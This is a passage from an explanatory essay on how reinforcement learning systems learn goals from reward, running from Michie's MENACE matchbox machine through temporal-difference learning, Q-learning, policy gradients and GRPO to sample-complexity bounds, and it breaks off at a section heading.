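# How machines learn a goal by trial and error

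## What it means to learn a goal from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, the field that builds computer systems whose behaviour comes from data or experience instead of hand-written rules. A reinforcement learning system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Barto and Sutton, in their textbook on the subject, identify two features that set it apart: the learner has to find good actions by trying them, and an action can affect every later score as well as the next one. Systems trained this way have beaten the best human players of backgammon and Go, and the companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots) use it to improve how well those models follow instructions and solve problems.

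### A machine made of matchboxes

The basic vocabulary applies to a machine with no electronics. In 1961, the British computer scientist Donald Michie built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, from matchboxes and coloured beads. He gave the rules in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). MENACE always moves first. Each box shows one position that the machine could face on its turn, and rotations and reflections of that position share the box. Michie counted 287 such positions, while Matthew Scroggs, who built a copy, gives 304 in *MENACE* (2015). Inside a box, each colour of bead stands for one empty square. To get a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, tilts it forward and plays in the square that matches the bead that rolls to the front. The human opponent replies, and the process repeats until the game ends.

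The boxes and beads are the agent, the system that acts. The board and the opponent make up its environment. The position on the board is the state, the agent's situation as far as its inputs reveal it. Marking a square is an action, and a game is an episode, one complete attempt. The beads in all the boxes form the policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. MENACE's policy involves chance, since any bead in the box might roll forward first. The reward is the number that scores what the agent has just done. MENACE gets one only when the game is over: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The operator delivers the reward by adding or removing beads.

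Because of symmetry, an empty board has only three different openings: the centre, a corner and the middle of a side. Michie put four beads for each in the box for the empty board, so each opening has a probability of 4/12. Suppose a corner bead rolls forward and MENACE wins. The operator returns the bead and adds three more of its colour. The box now holds seven corner beads out of 15, so the next game will open in the corner with probability 7/15, about 47%. If MENACE loses instead, the operator keeps the bead out, which leaves three corner beads out of 11 and lowers the probability to about 27%.

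Every other box opened during the game gets the same treatment, whether its move was good or bad. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. Michie's crude but sensible answer was to put fewer beads in the later boxes, because a later move is more likely to have decided the game. He used three beads per colour for MENACE's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. The same reward therefore shifts the odds much more in a late box, as the following arithmetic shows for a box with three different moves open.

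| Result of the game | Chance of repeating the move, opening box (4 beads per colour) | Chance of repeating the move, last box (1 bead per colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any game | 4/12 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Win | 7/15 = 47% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Draw | 5/13 = 38% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Loss | 3/11 = 27% | 0/2 = 0% |

One more term needs the same machine. Value is the total future reward expected from a state or an action, with later rewards usually counted for less. Say that from some position MENACE would go on to win half its games, draw a quarter and lose a quarter. The value of that position is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.5, even though the reward for reaching it is zero. MENACE itself stores no values, only beads. Many later systems do store them. Barto and Sutton describe a player of the same game that keeps a table with one number per position, its current estimate of the chance of winning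 from there, and usually picks the move that leads to the highest number. (How experience makes such numbers accurate depends on the learning rule.)

The matchboxes did learn. In the first tournament, which Scroggs puts at 220 games over 16 hours, MENACE drew consistently after 20 games, and a draw is the best possible result against sound play. Michie then tried more unusual lines of play and beat the machine for a while, until it stopped losing to those too.

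### What nobody tells the learner

People often say that a system like this was never programmed to recognise its goal. This is true of MENACE, but only in a limited sense. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that his teachers told him a deterministic machine could never do anything new, and that he then watched game programs produce behaviour that appeared not to have been programmed in. That impression proves little by itself, since some of those programs used hand-written rules to evaluate positions.

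The operator has to know what winning is, and hands out beads after seeing three noughts in a row on the board. Nothing inside the boxes represents a line of three. No bead marks the centre as worth more than an edge, or two crosses in a row as a threat that MENACE must block. At the start, the move that blocks has exactly as many beads as a move that loses immediately. If the blocking move later has most of the beads in its box, that is only because of the games MENACE has won, drawn and lost.

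Michie still supplied the list of positions, the legal moves, the decision to treat mirror images as the same position, and a bead schedule that builds in a guess about which moves deserve credit. He did not describe the goal or the positions that lead to it, so the same boxes would learn to lose if the operator added three beads for a loss and removed one for a win.

Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, which he described in 1959, scored a position by adding up weighted features of the board, and it learned the weights from play. It did not learn the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces. Samuel noted that if the sign of that term is reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning can only make it better at giving its pieces away. So the experimenter has to fix the sign, and Samuel regarded it as one of the instructions that define the task.

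Even with a correct test of success, what the machine learns depends on the games it plays. In Chalkdust's *Menace*, Oliver Child describes training a computer version of MENACE that he wrote for hundreds of games against an opponent that moved at random. When he played the program himself, it sometimes made irrational moves, because the random opponent had often failed to block and careless play had won games and earned beads. When the program trained against a perfect opponent, it lost so often that some boxes ran out of beads. One was the box for the empty board, and with no bead to draw from it, the program could not start a game. Child put more beads in that box, and learning took longer.

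Michie had met related difficulties when he simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer. Learning against random play took far longer than learning against an expert, because an expert keeps the game within a small part of the tree of possible games. Neither of his two runs against a random opponent reached faultless play. He blamed reinforcements so strong that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions". Drawing beads at random makes the machine explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. But it can no longer try a move that has lost its last bead, even if the move was good.

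### A score in place of the answer

Much of machine learning is supervised, meaning that a teacher gives the learner examples with the correct response to each. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* gives the example of 500 images that show bikes and 500 that do not, each labelled accordingly. A supervised version of MENACE would need an expert to write the best move on each box.

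A supervised label identifies the right move and implies that no other move is better. A reward provides much less information. When MENACE loses after opening in a corner, the corner's share of the beads in the box falls from 4/12 to 3/11, and the other two openings rise to 4/11 each. They rise equally because the loss doesn't show which of them is better. It doesn't even show that the corner was a mistake, since the blunder may have come later. What the learner can learn also depends on its own choices. If MENACE stops opening in the centre, it learns nothing more about that opening, whereas a supervised learner receives its examples whatever it does.

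Learning from reward doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Barto and Sutton point out that for interactive tasks it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of all the situations the system will meet. Their history of the field describes two experiments in balancing a pole hinged to a movable cart. In 1964 Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith trained a controller with a teacher that could already balance the pole. In 1968 Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers gave their program only a failure signal, which came when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track.

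A machine that learns from results is also not limited by its teacher's skill. Samuel reported that in eight or ten hours of machine time, a program could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote it.

### Where the reward comes from

The number has to come from somewhere, and designers today rely on three main sources.

One source of reward is a score or rule that belongs to the environment. The rules of noughts and crosses determine who has won, and most video games keep a running score. Plaat recounts that in 2013 a simple neural network learned to play Atari video games with only the pixels on the screen as input. Rewards of this kind cost almost nothing, so a computer can play as many games as its owners can afford to run.

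For mathematics and programming, designers write a program that checks the result. It compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs the submitted code through unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's output. Researchers call a reward computed this way a verifiable reward. Unlike in supervised learning, the learner never sees the right answer, even though somebody often has it. If a system produces 40 lines of algebra and receives a 0, the reward shows only that the last line was wrong. The system has to locate the error and work out what to write instead without being told.

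No program can check whether a summary is fair or a reply tactful, so designers collect judgements, typically by showing people (or another AI system) two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They then train a network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. It can score far more answers than any group of people could read. This method uses both kinds of learning, because the reward model learns from labelled examples and the language model then learns from the reward model's scores.

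These newer sources of reward have extended the old framework without replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that runs from the classical theory to today's reasoning models, keeps the usual notation of states, actions and rewards and extends it to preference rewards and objectives that rest on a verifier. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy is the network, and one written answer is an episode. The reward often arrives once, at the end, as it does for the matchboxes. A reward that is zero except at rare moments is called a sparse reward. Whatever its source, the reward stands in for the intended goal, meaning what the designers want achieved, and it can fail to match how well that goal is met.

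### Where the idea came from

The principle is older than computers. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike called it the law of effect, and Barto and Sutton credit him as perhaps the first to state it succinctly. In 1911 he wrote that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. MENACE implements this law almost literally, with a drawing on a box representing the situation and beads representing the strength of the connection.

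Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in a 1948 report, and Turing (1950) returned to the idea. A punishment signal should make the events just before it unlikely to be repeated, and a reward signal should do the opposite. He added that these definitions presuppose no feelings in the machine. He had taught one such "child machine" a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox to count as a real success. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he noted, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their total number. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which a teacher could give the machine orders in some language.

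Samuel's checkers program followed in 1959 and MENACE in 1961. According to Barto and Sutton, many researchers in the 1960s used the language of reward and punishment for systems that learned from labelled examples, and work on real trial-and-error learning became rare until it revived in the early 1980s. Barto and Sutton both took part in that revival.

### Three questions

A machine that learns a goal from reward must work out which inputs are promising and which are bad, with only a score to guide it. Samuel gave his program a list of 38 features of the board, apart from the advantage in pieces, and did not tell it which ones mattered or whether each was good or bad. Over one series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed.

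Turing's example of the sore child raises the question of why complex goals take so much experience to learn, and how much of that experience is unavoidable. MENACE could have a box for every position. Backgammon has about 10^20 positions, so a system learning it will see only a tiny fraction of them and must apply what it learns from those to the rest.

Child's program earned its beads under the correct rules of the game and still played badly against a person. A trained system's learned goal is the outcome it actually pursues, judged by what it does in new conditions. This may differ from the goal that the reward was meant to teach, which leaves open what the system can be relied on to achieve once the conditions of training no longer hold.

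## How value spreads from a reward to the inputs that precede it

MENACE's operator treats every move of a lost game alike. A learner that stores values for positions can judge each move by the position it leads to, without waiting for the game to end.

### Return and value

The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counted for less. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

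G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end: a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. It also makes speed matter. Suppose a robot gets 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 the rest of the time. Without discounting, an escape after ten steps and an escape after 10,000 have the same return, so the robot will not learn to hurry.

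A state's value is its expected return under the current policy. Because the return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, values obey a similar rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the average of r + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over the actions the policy might pick and their possible results. The equation relates each state only to the states that can come right after it.

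A small example shows how value can differ from reward. An agent moves at random around a grid of 25 squares with γ = 0.9, and bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and takes it nearer the middle. Solving the 25 Bellman equations gives A a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent lands where it is likely to hit the edge. B has a value of 5.3, more than its reward of 5. Moves from the centre square give no reward, but its neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4. Multiplying their average, 0.75, by 0.9 gives the centre a value of about 0.7.

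### Five squares in a row

Solving the equations requires knowing where every action leads and how often. A learner usually knows neither, so it uses one observed step in place of the average:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes". The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the state's value as estimated from the latest step, r + γV(s′), minus the value the learner expected. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error the learner corrects in one update. This method, called temporal-difference learning, corrects one estimate using another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

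In this example, an agent walks through a corridor of five squares, from s1 to s5, one square at a time. Its only reward is 1, which it receives on leaving s5, and the episode then ends. We set α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and every value starts at 0.

On the first pass, no values change during the first four steps. Each step has a reward of 0 and leads to a square with a value of 0, so the prediction error is 0. When the agent leaves s5, the error is 1, and V(s5) becomes 0.5. On the second pass, the step from s4 to s5 still has a reward of 0, but s5 now has a value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and V(s4) becomes 0.225. V(s5) then rises to 0.75. On the third pass, s3 gets its first nonzero value, half of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

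| Pass | V(s1) | V(s2) | V(s3) | V(s4) | V(s5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

No reward directly follows s1, s2, s3 or s4, so each gains value only from the square after it. Removing the reward after pass five shows this. On pass six V(s5) drops to 0.484, but V(s4) rises to 0.802, and the three squares before it rise as well. Each is still moving toward the value of the next square, which has not yet fallen when the update happens. On pass seven V(s4) falls too, while V(s3) keeps rising, so the decline moves back one square per pass, as the earlier increase did.

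A dead end off the corridor would keep a value of 0, and a pit with a reward of −1 would spread values of −1, −0.9 and −0.81 back along the path to it. A learner can therefore come to treat some inputs as promising and others as bad without any description of exits or pits. After many passes, as the values settle, leaving s5 produces almost no prediction error, even though the reward has not changed. Neuroscientists have also recorded this pattern in dopamine cells.

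### Why not wait for the result?

The corridor is a poor example of the benefits of bootstrapping. A learner could instead wait until the episode ends and move the value of every square towards the return that followed it. With the same α, this would give s1 a value of 0.33 after one pass, whereas temporal-difference learning needs five passes to give it a nonzero value.

Bootstrapping does better when results vary by chance. Suppose a learner has records of eight episodes, with no discounting. One began in state A, moved to state B without reward, and ended without reward. The other seven began in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. Six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1, so B's value is 3/4. Averaging the returns gives A a value of 0, because the only episode that went through A ended without reward. Temporal-difference learning, repeated on the same records until the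 values settle, gives A a value of 3/4, because A always led to B.

The answer of 0 fits the records perfectly, but 3/4 will predict new episodes better, provided that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. This condition, called the Markov property, underlies most of the theory. If passing through A spoiled the reward at B, 0 would be closer to the truth. A learner that answers 3/4 applies what it knows from seven other episodes to a state it has visited once.

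Temporal-difference learning also had smaller errors than waiting for the result in a random version of the corridor, averaged over 100 runs. In this version, the agent starts in the middle, steps left or right with equal probability, and earns 1 only if it leaves on the right. Nobody has proved that this advantage holds in general, and many systems use a compromise that passes part of each prediction error back to several earlier states at once.

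### Learning which action to take

State values help an agent choose only if it knows where each action leads. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, removes this requirement by storing a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The "max" stands for the highest number among all the actions b available in the next state.

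Suppose s3 also has a side door that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Taking the door is a mistake, because walking on is worth 0.81 in the long run. But if the learner happens to use the door on its first visit, the door's estimated value rises to 0.25 while the estimate for walking on is still 0. A learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate will use the door in every later episode and never find the exit. The usual remedy is to take a random action on some steps, say 10% of them.

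The "max" lets the learner explore without lowering its estimates of the best route. Suppose it leaves by the door half the time. With that behaviour, walking on from s2 is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81), or about 0.59. Q-learning still moves the estimate for walking on from s2 towards 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, the value of the best route.

Q-learning updates towards the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different one, and this can reduce the reward it collects while it is still exploring. In a standard test, an agent has to walk along the top of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and 10% of the agent's actions are random. Q-learning learns the shortest route, right at the edge, and the agent regularly falls off. A similar method called Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer route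 away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

Taking the "max" also favors actions that have been lucky. Suppose one choice ends the episode with a reward of 0, and another leads to a state with many actions whose rewards scatter widely around −0.1. The second choice is worse on average, whichever action follows, but some of those actions will have given high rewards so far. The max selects those actions, so Q-learning at first strongly prefers the second choice. Double Q-learning largely corrects this by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value.

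### When Q-learning must succeed

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the numbers converge to the true values of the best actions with probability 1. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the state and action determine the average reward and the odds of each next state.
- The rewards stay within some fixed limit, and γ is below 1. (The proof extends to γ = 1 if every episode is bound to end.)
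- The learner keeps its numbers in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each action in each state.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the learner can correct any initial error. The sum of their squares converges to about 1.64, so the updates shrink fast enough for chance variation to average out. A constant rate of 0.5 does not meet the condition and works in the corridor only because nothing there is random.

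The proof turns the learner's history into a card game. Each step gets a card that records its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card holds the initial values. To take action a in state s, the player discards cards from the top until one matches both, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads equals the learning rate on that card. If the coin lands tails, the player discards that card too and keeps looking. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward and moves to the next state on the card, with only the cards underneath left to play. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value, and the game ends.

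Watkins and Dayan showed that the numbers in the Q-table always equal the best discounted scores a player could expect from this game. They also showed that the game's odds and rewards approach those of the real environment as the deck grows, so the table must approach the true values.

This is a strong result for such a simple rule, but its conditions are demanding. No learner can try every action infinitely many times, and the theorem does not estimate how close a finite number of trials will get. Watkins and Dayan point out that in an environment governed by chance, no method could guarantee the best policy with less exploration. Of the theorem's conditions, designers most often give up the look-up table.

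### Inputs the learner has never seen

A table has nothing to offer for a state that the agent has not visited, which in a large game means almost every state. The solution is to compute the value from the input with a formula that has adjustable numbers, called weights. The learner then changes the weights instead of a table entry:

w ← w + α[r + γV(s′, w) − V(s, w)] ∇V(s, w)

The prediction error is the same as before. The last factor, the gradient, measures how strongly each weight affects the estimated value of s, so the weights that affect it most change the most.

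In the corridor, the formula could multiply a single weight by the position, which runs from 0.2 at s1 to 1 at s5. The first pass raises the weight from 0 to 0.5, which gives all five squares values, from 0.1 for s1 to 0.5 for s5, although the agent has received only one reward. But the formula gives the same values to squares with the same position numbers in a dead-end passage, even if the agent has never been there. It also cannot match the correct values, which run from 0.656 to 1, because they don't lie on a straight line through zero.

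So the value the formula gives an unseen input depends on which seen inputs it treats as similar. When people write the list of features by hand, as in Samuel's checkers program, they largely decide which inputs count as similar. A neural network can develop its own features, because the same prediction errors adjust all the layers of weights between the input and the value. If two screens of a game look alike but lead to different results, the errors push the weights towards whatever distinguishes them. The inputs the network comes to treat as similar may not be the ones a designer would have chosen.

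### How learning can run away

Sharing weights can also push values away from the right answer, even with only two states. Suppose the first state has the value w and leads to the second, which has the value 2w. Every reward is 0, so the right answer is w = 0. The prediction error at the first state is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, so with α = 0.1, each update there multiplies w by 1.08. The update raises the first value towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight and rises by more. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 such updates.

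The next step would normally more than cancel this growth. When the episode ends after the second state with a reward of 0, the error there is −2w, and the update multiplies w by 0.6. The weight grows without limit only if the learner updates the first state at least seven times as often as the second. This cannot happen if the learner updates every step of its own complete episodes, but it can if the learner learns about one policy from data that another policy produced.

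*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave the best-known example of this kind of learning diverging. Its usual form has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is 0, which the weights can represent exactly. The learner tries to evaluate a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but its data come from a policy that visits all seven equally often. The weights grow without limit for any positive learning rate, even if each update uses the exact average over all possible next states, so random variation in the data is not the cause. The same method converges if it updates each state as often as the evaluated policy would visit it.

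The "deadly triad" is researchers' name for the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, training on data from a different policy, and using a formula with shared weights. Methods with only two of the three can avoid the problem, but each is hard to give up because bootstrapping saves memory and often reduces the experience needed, training on data from other policies lets a system reuse old records, and large problems need shared weights.

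Baird also proposed a remedy, the residual-gradient method. The ordinary update treats the target as fixed, although the target also depends on the weights. The residual-gradient method takes that dependence into account and reduces the error directly. It converges under mild conditions, but it is slow and can converge to the wrong values. Suppose state A leads half the time to B, which always gives a reward of 1, and half the time to C, which always gives 0. The correct values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With these values, the step out of A always produces an error of 1/2 in one direction or the other. A learner that minimises the average squared error over single observed steps will instead settle on 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C, because spreading the error over two steps, 1/4 on each, gives a smaller total squared error than a single error of 1/2.

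Most designers have kept the faster updates and added ways to stabilise them. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, trains on past steps drawn at random from a store. It also computes its targets with an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, so the targets respond less quickly to changes in the estimates. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites this network as a success for a family of methods that lack theoretical support, most of which can diverge. Bista warns against assuming that convergence in tables carries over to neural networks. It seems that the proofs explain why the mechanism makes sense, but confidence in any particular large system has to come from testing it.

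### Changing the policy directly

A modern family of methods, called policy gradients, does with a neural network what MENACE did with beads: it changes the odds of each action without needing values. The network turns each state into a probability for every action, and the learner adjusts the weights, θ (theta), to make actions with good results more likely. Ronald Williams introduced the first such method, REINFORCE, in 1992. After each episode it makes this update for every action taken:

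θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s, θ)

Here π(a|s, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s, and G is the return from that point on. The gradient factor is the direction that most increases this probability, divided by the probability. The division compensates for how often each action is updated, since an action with a 90% chance gets nine times as many updates as one with a 10% chance. Without it, the policy could come to favor the more common action just because it is chosen more often.

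Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, in ways that depend on an environment the learner doesn't know. The policy gradient theorem shows that the learner can estimate the direction in which expected return rises fastest without knowing how those visits would change. Its own episodes are enough, because the states it visits under its current policy already occur in the right proportions. On average, a small enough step in the estimated direction improves the policy. With suitably shrinking steps, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

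These methods can also learn to mix actions. In one example, three squares in a row look identical to the learner, each step gives a reward of −1, and left and right are reversed in the middle square. A learner that takes the higher-valued action, except for a random action 10% of the time, gets a return of −44 at best. A learner that chooses right with a probability of about 0.59 gets −11.6.

Credit assignment is much cruder in REINFORCE than in the corridor. REINFORCE multiplies the update for each action by the return G, which counts all the rewards that came after the action, including those it did nothing to cause. Only averaging over many episodes separates the useful actions from those that happened to be present, so learning can be slow. A large part of the remedy is to subtract a baseline, the return the learner would normally expect, from G and multiply by the difference, which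 is called the advantage.

Suppose MENACE's three openings were equally likely in such a system, the average reward so far was 0, and a corner opening won a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the corner opening's score would rise by 2/3 and the other two scores would each fall by 1/3. The probability of choosing the corner would rise from 33% to 58%. If the average reward had already been 1, the same win would have left the scores unchanged.

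Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the learner, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects cancel on average. It also removes a lot of noise. On a test problem with ten slot machines that all pay around 4, learning is much worse without a baseline, since almost every pull then looks like a success. Many systems train a second network to estimate state values and use those estimates as the baseline when training the policy.

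### Eight answers to one question

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics, needs no second network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

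If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It also uses a limit from an earlier method called PPO. Moving a token's probability past this limit brings no further gain, which keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

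In the basic form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer gets +1.73 and a sound first step in a wrong answer gets −0.58. Comparing the answers partly corrects this. A phrase that appears in one of the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones gets a total of 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. A step that appears in both correct answers and only one wrong answer gets a total of about +2.9. This account is rough, since the same words can affect the network differently in different contexts, but it shows how a useful step can gain probability even though no program or person has marked it as useful.

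The size of the advantages depends on how rare success is:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

### When every attempt fails

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing about the question from the group, even if one answer contained only one mistake. A separate penalty for drifting away from the original model may still change the weights, but it doesn't move them towards a solution. The same happens when all eight answers are correct, but this matters less.

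On hard questions, all eight answers usually fail. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, this happens about 92% of the time, since 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

Penalizing failure doesn't solve the problem. If each wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0, the mean would be −1 and the advantages would still be zero. Without a baseline, the penalties would make the answers the model happened to write less likely, but these changes cancel on average when every available answer fails. MENACE could learn from its losses because it also had draws and wins to compare them with.

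Temporal-difference learning has the same limitation. When all values start at zero, every prediction error in the corridor is zero until the agent first leaves s5, so no value changes however long it wanders among the other four squares. Starting the values high helps a little. Each unrewarded visit then produces a negative prediction error that lowers the square's value, so an agent that prefers high values moves on to squares it has tried less often. This teaches it where the reward has not been, but it still has to reach the exit before any square can gain value from the reward.

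## Mathematical results on how much experience a goal requires

Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires the learner to try every action infinitely often. Theorists can prove that a finite number of tries is enough if they accept a weaker guarantee, in which the learner may end up slightly short of the best policy and has a small probability of failing altogether. They call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

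### The cost of a table

Suppose a problem has S states, A actions in each state, and episodes of H steps (H is called the horizon), with a reward between 0 and 1 on each step. The learner has to return a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, and it has to manage this with probability at least 1 − δ. On the hardest problem of a given size, the best learner needs about

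SAH³/ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a minimax result: it takes the worst problem for each learner and then the learner that copes best. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Zhang and colleagues with settling the rate. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved the lower half, which is that on some problems every learner needs at least (1/3456) × (SAH³/ε²) × ln(1/δ) episodes on average.

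With S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 4 × 8,000 / 0.01 = 3.2 × 10⁸. An ε of 0.1 is fairly strict, since it is half a percent of the maximum total reward of 20. If we include the constant and set δ to 5%, the proven minimum is only about 280,000 episodes, so the formula is more reliable as a guide to how the number of episodes needed grows than as a literal count.

The proof uses a problem in which the agent starts in a waiting room, chooses when to leave, walks down a branching tree to one of its leaves, and takes an action there. It then lands either in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step near the end of the episode, or in a bad state, which gives none. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of leaving time, leaf and action raises the chance of the good state slightly, from 50% to about 52% with the numbers above. The number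 of combinations is proportional to H × S × A. Telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one takes a number of tosses proportional to 1 over the bias squared. The bias here is roughly ε/H, so each combination needs about H²/ε² tries. Multiplying the number of combinations by the tries each one needs gives SAH³/ε².

Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the required experience by 8. If the environment follows the same rules at every step, H³ becomes H² and the factor is 4. Halving ε multiplies the required experience by 4 in both cases.

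A policy for this problem picks one of 4 actions in each of 100 states at each of 20 steps, so there are 4²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰⁴, policies. The formula shows that the learner doesn't have to test them one by one, because each episode gives it evidence about a great many of them.

The problem is the number of states, S, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten extra yes/no features multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which takes the example from 3.2 × 10⁸ to 3.3 × 10¹¹ states. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, about 10¹²⁰. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. It applies in full only to a learner that treats every state as unrelated to every other, such as one that uses a look-up table.

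### A lock with 20 steps

A task can be short but hard to learn by trial and error. One example is a combination lock that takes 20 steps, with 4 possible actions at each step. Only one sequence opens the lock and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. Choosing actions at random succeeds once in 4²⁰ attempts on average, or about 1.1 × 10¹², which would take about 35 years at a thousand attempts per second.

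Now suppose the learner can see after each step whether it is still on track. It tries the actions at the first step until one works, keeps that one, and moves on to the second step. This takes at most 4 × 20 = 80 attempts. (In fact 61 are enough, because after three wrong actions the fourth must be right.)

Seeing its progress helps a learner only if it uses that information. If Q-learning starts with all its values at zero, it chooses actions at random until its first reward, which still takes about 10¹² attempts.

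If the learner sees only the final result, no method avoids the exponential search. Each failure rules out one sequence, so even a learner that never repeats itself needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average. This is consistent with the formula for tables because, with no sign of progress, each different history of actions is in effect a separate state, and there are about 1.5 × 10¹² of them.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, based their proofs on a two-action combination lock, which is a binary tree with a reward at one leaf. The number of attempts needed to find the reward grows exponentially with the tree's depth, even if the learner knows everything about the tree except where the reward is.

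Between the extremes, the cost depends on how long the learner has to go without a signal:

| When the learner sees whether it is on track | Attempts needed at most by a systematic learner |
|---|---|
| After every step | 20 × 4 = 80 |
| After every 5 steps | 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 |
| After every 10 steps | 2 × 4¹⁰ ≈ 2.1 million |
| Only at the end | 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² |

The number of acceptable solutions matters too. If a million different sequences opened the lock, random trying would take about 1.1 million attempts.

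A complex goal takes a lot of experience to learn when success requires a long sequence of particular choices, few other sequences would work, the learner can observe nothing along the way that distinguishes progress from failure, and it starts with no tendency to make the right choices. A long task that lacks one of these properties can take little experience to learn.

### Why good features are not enough

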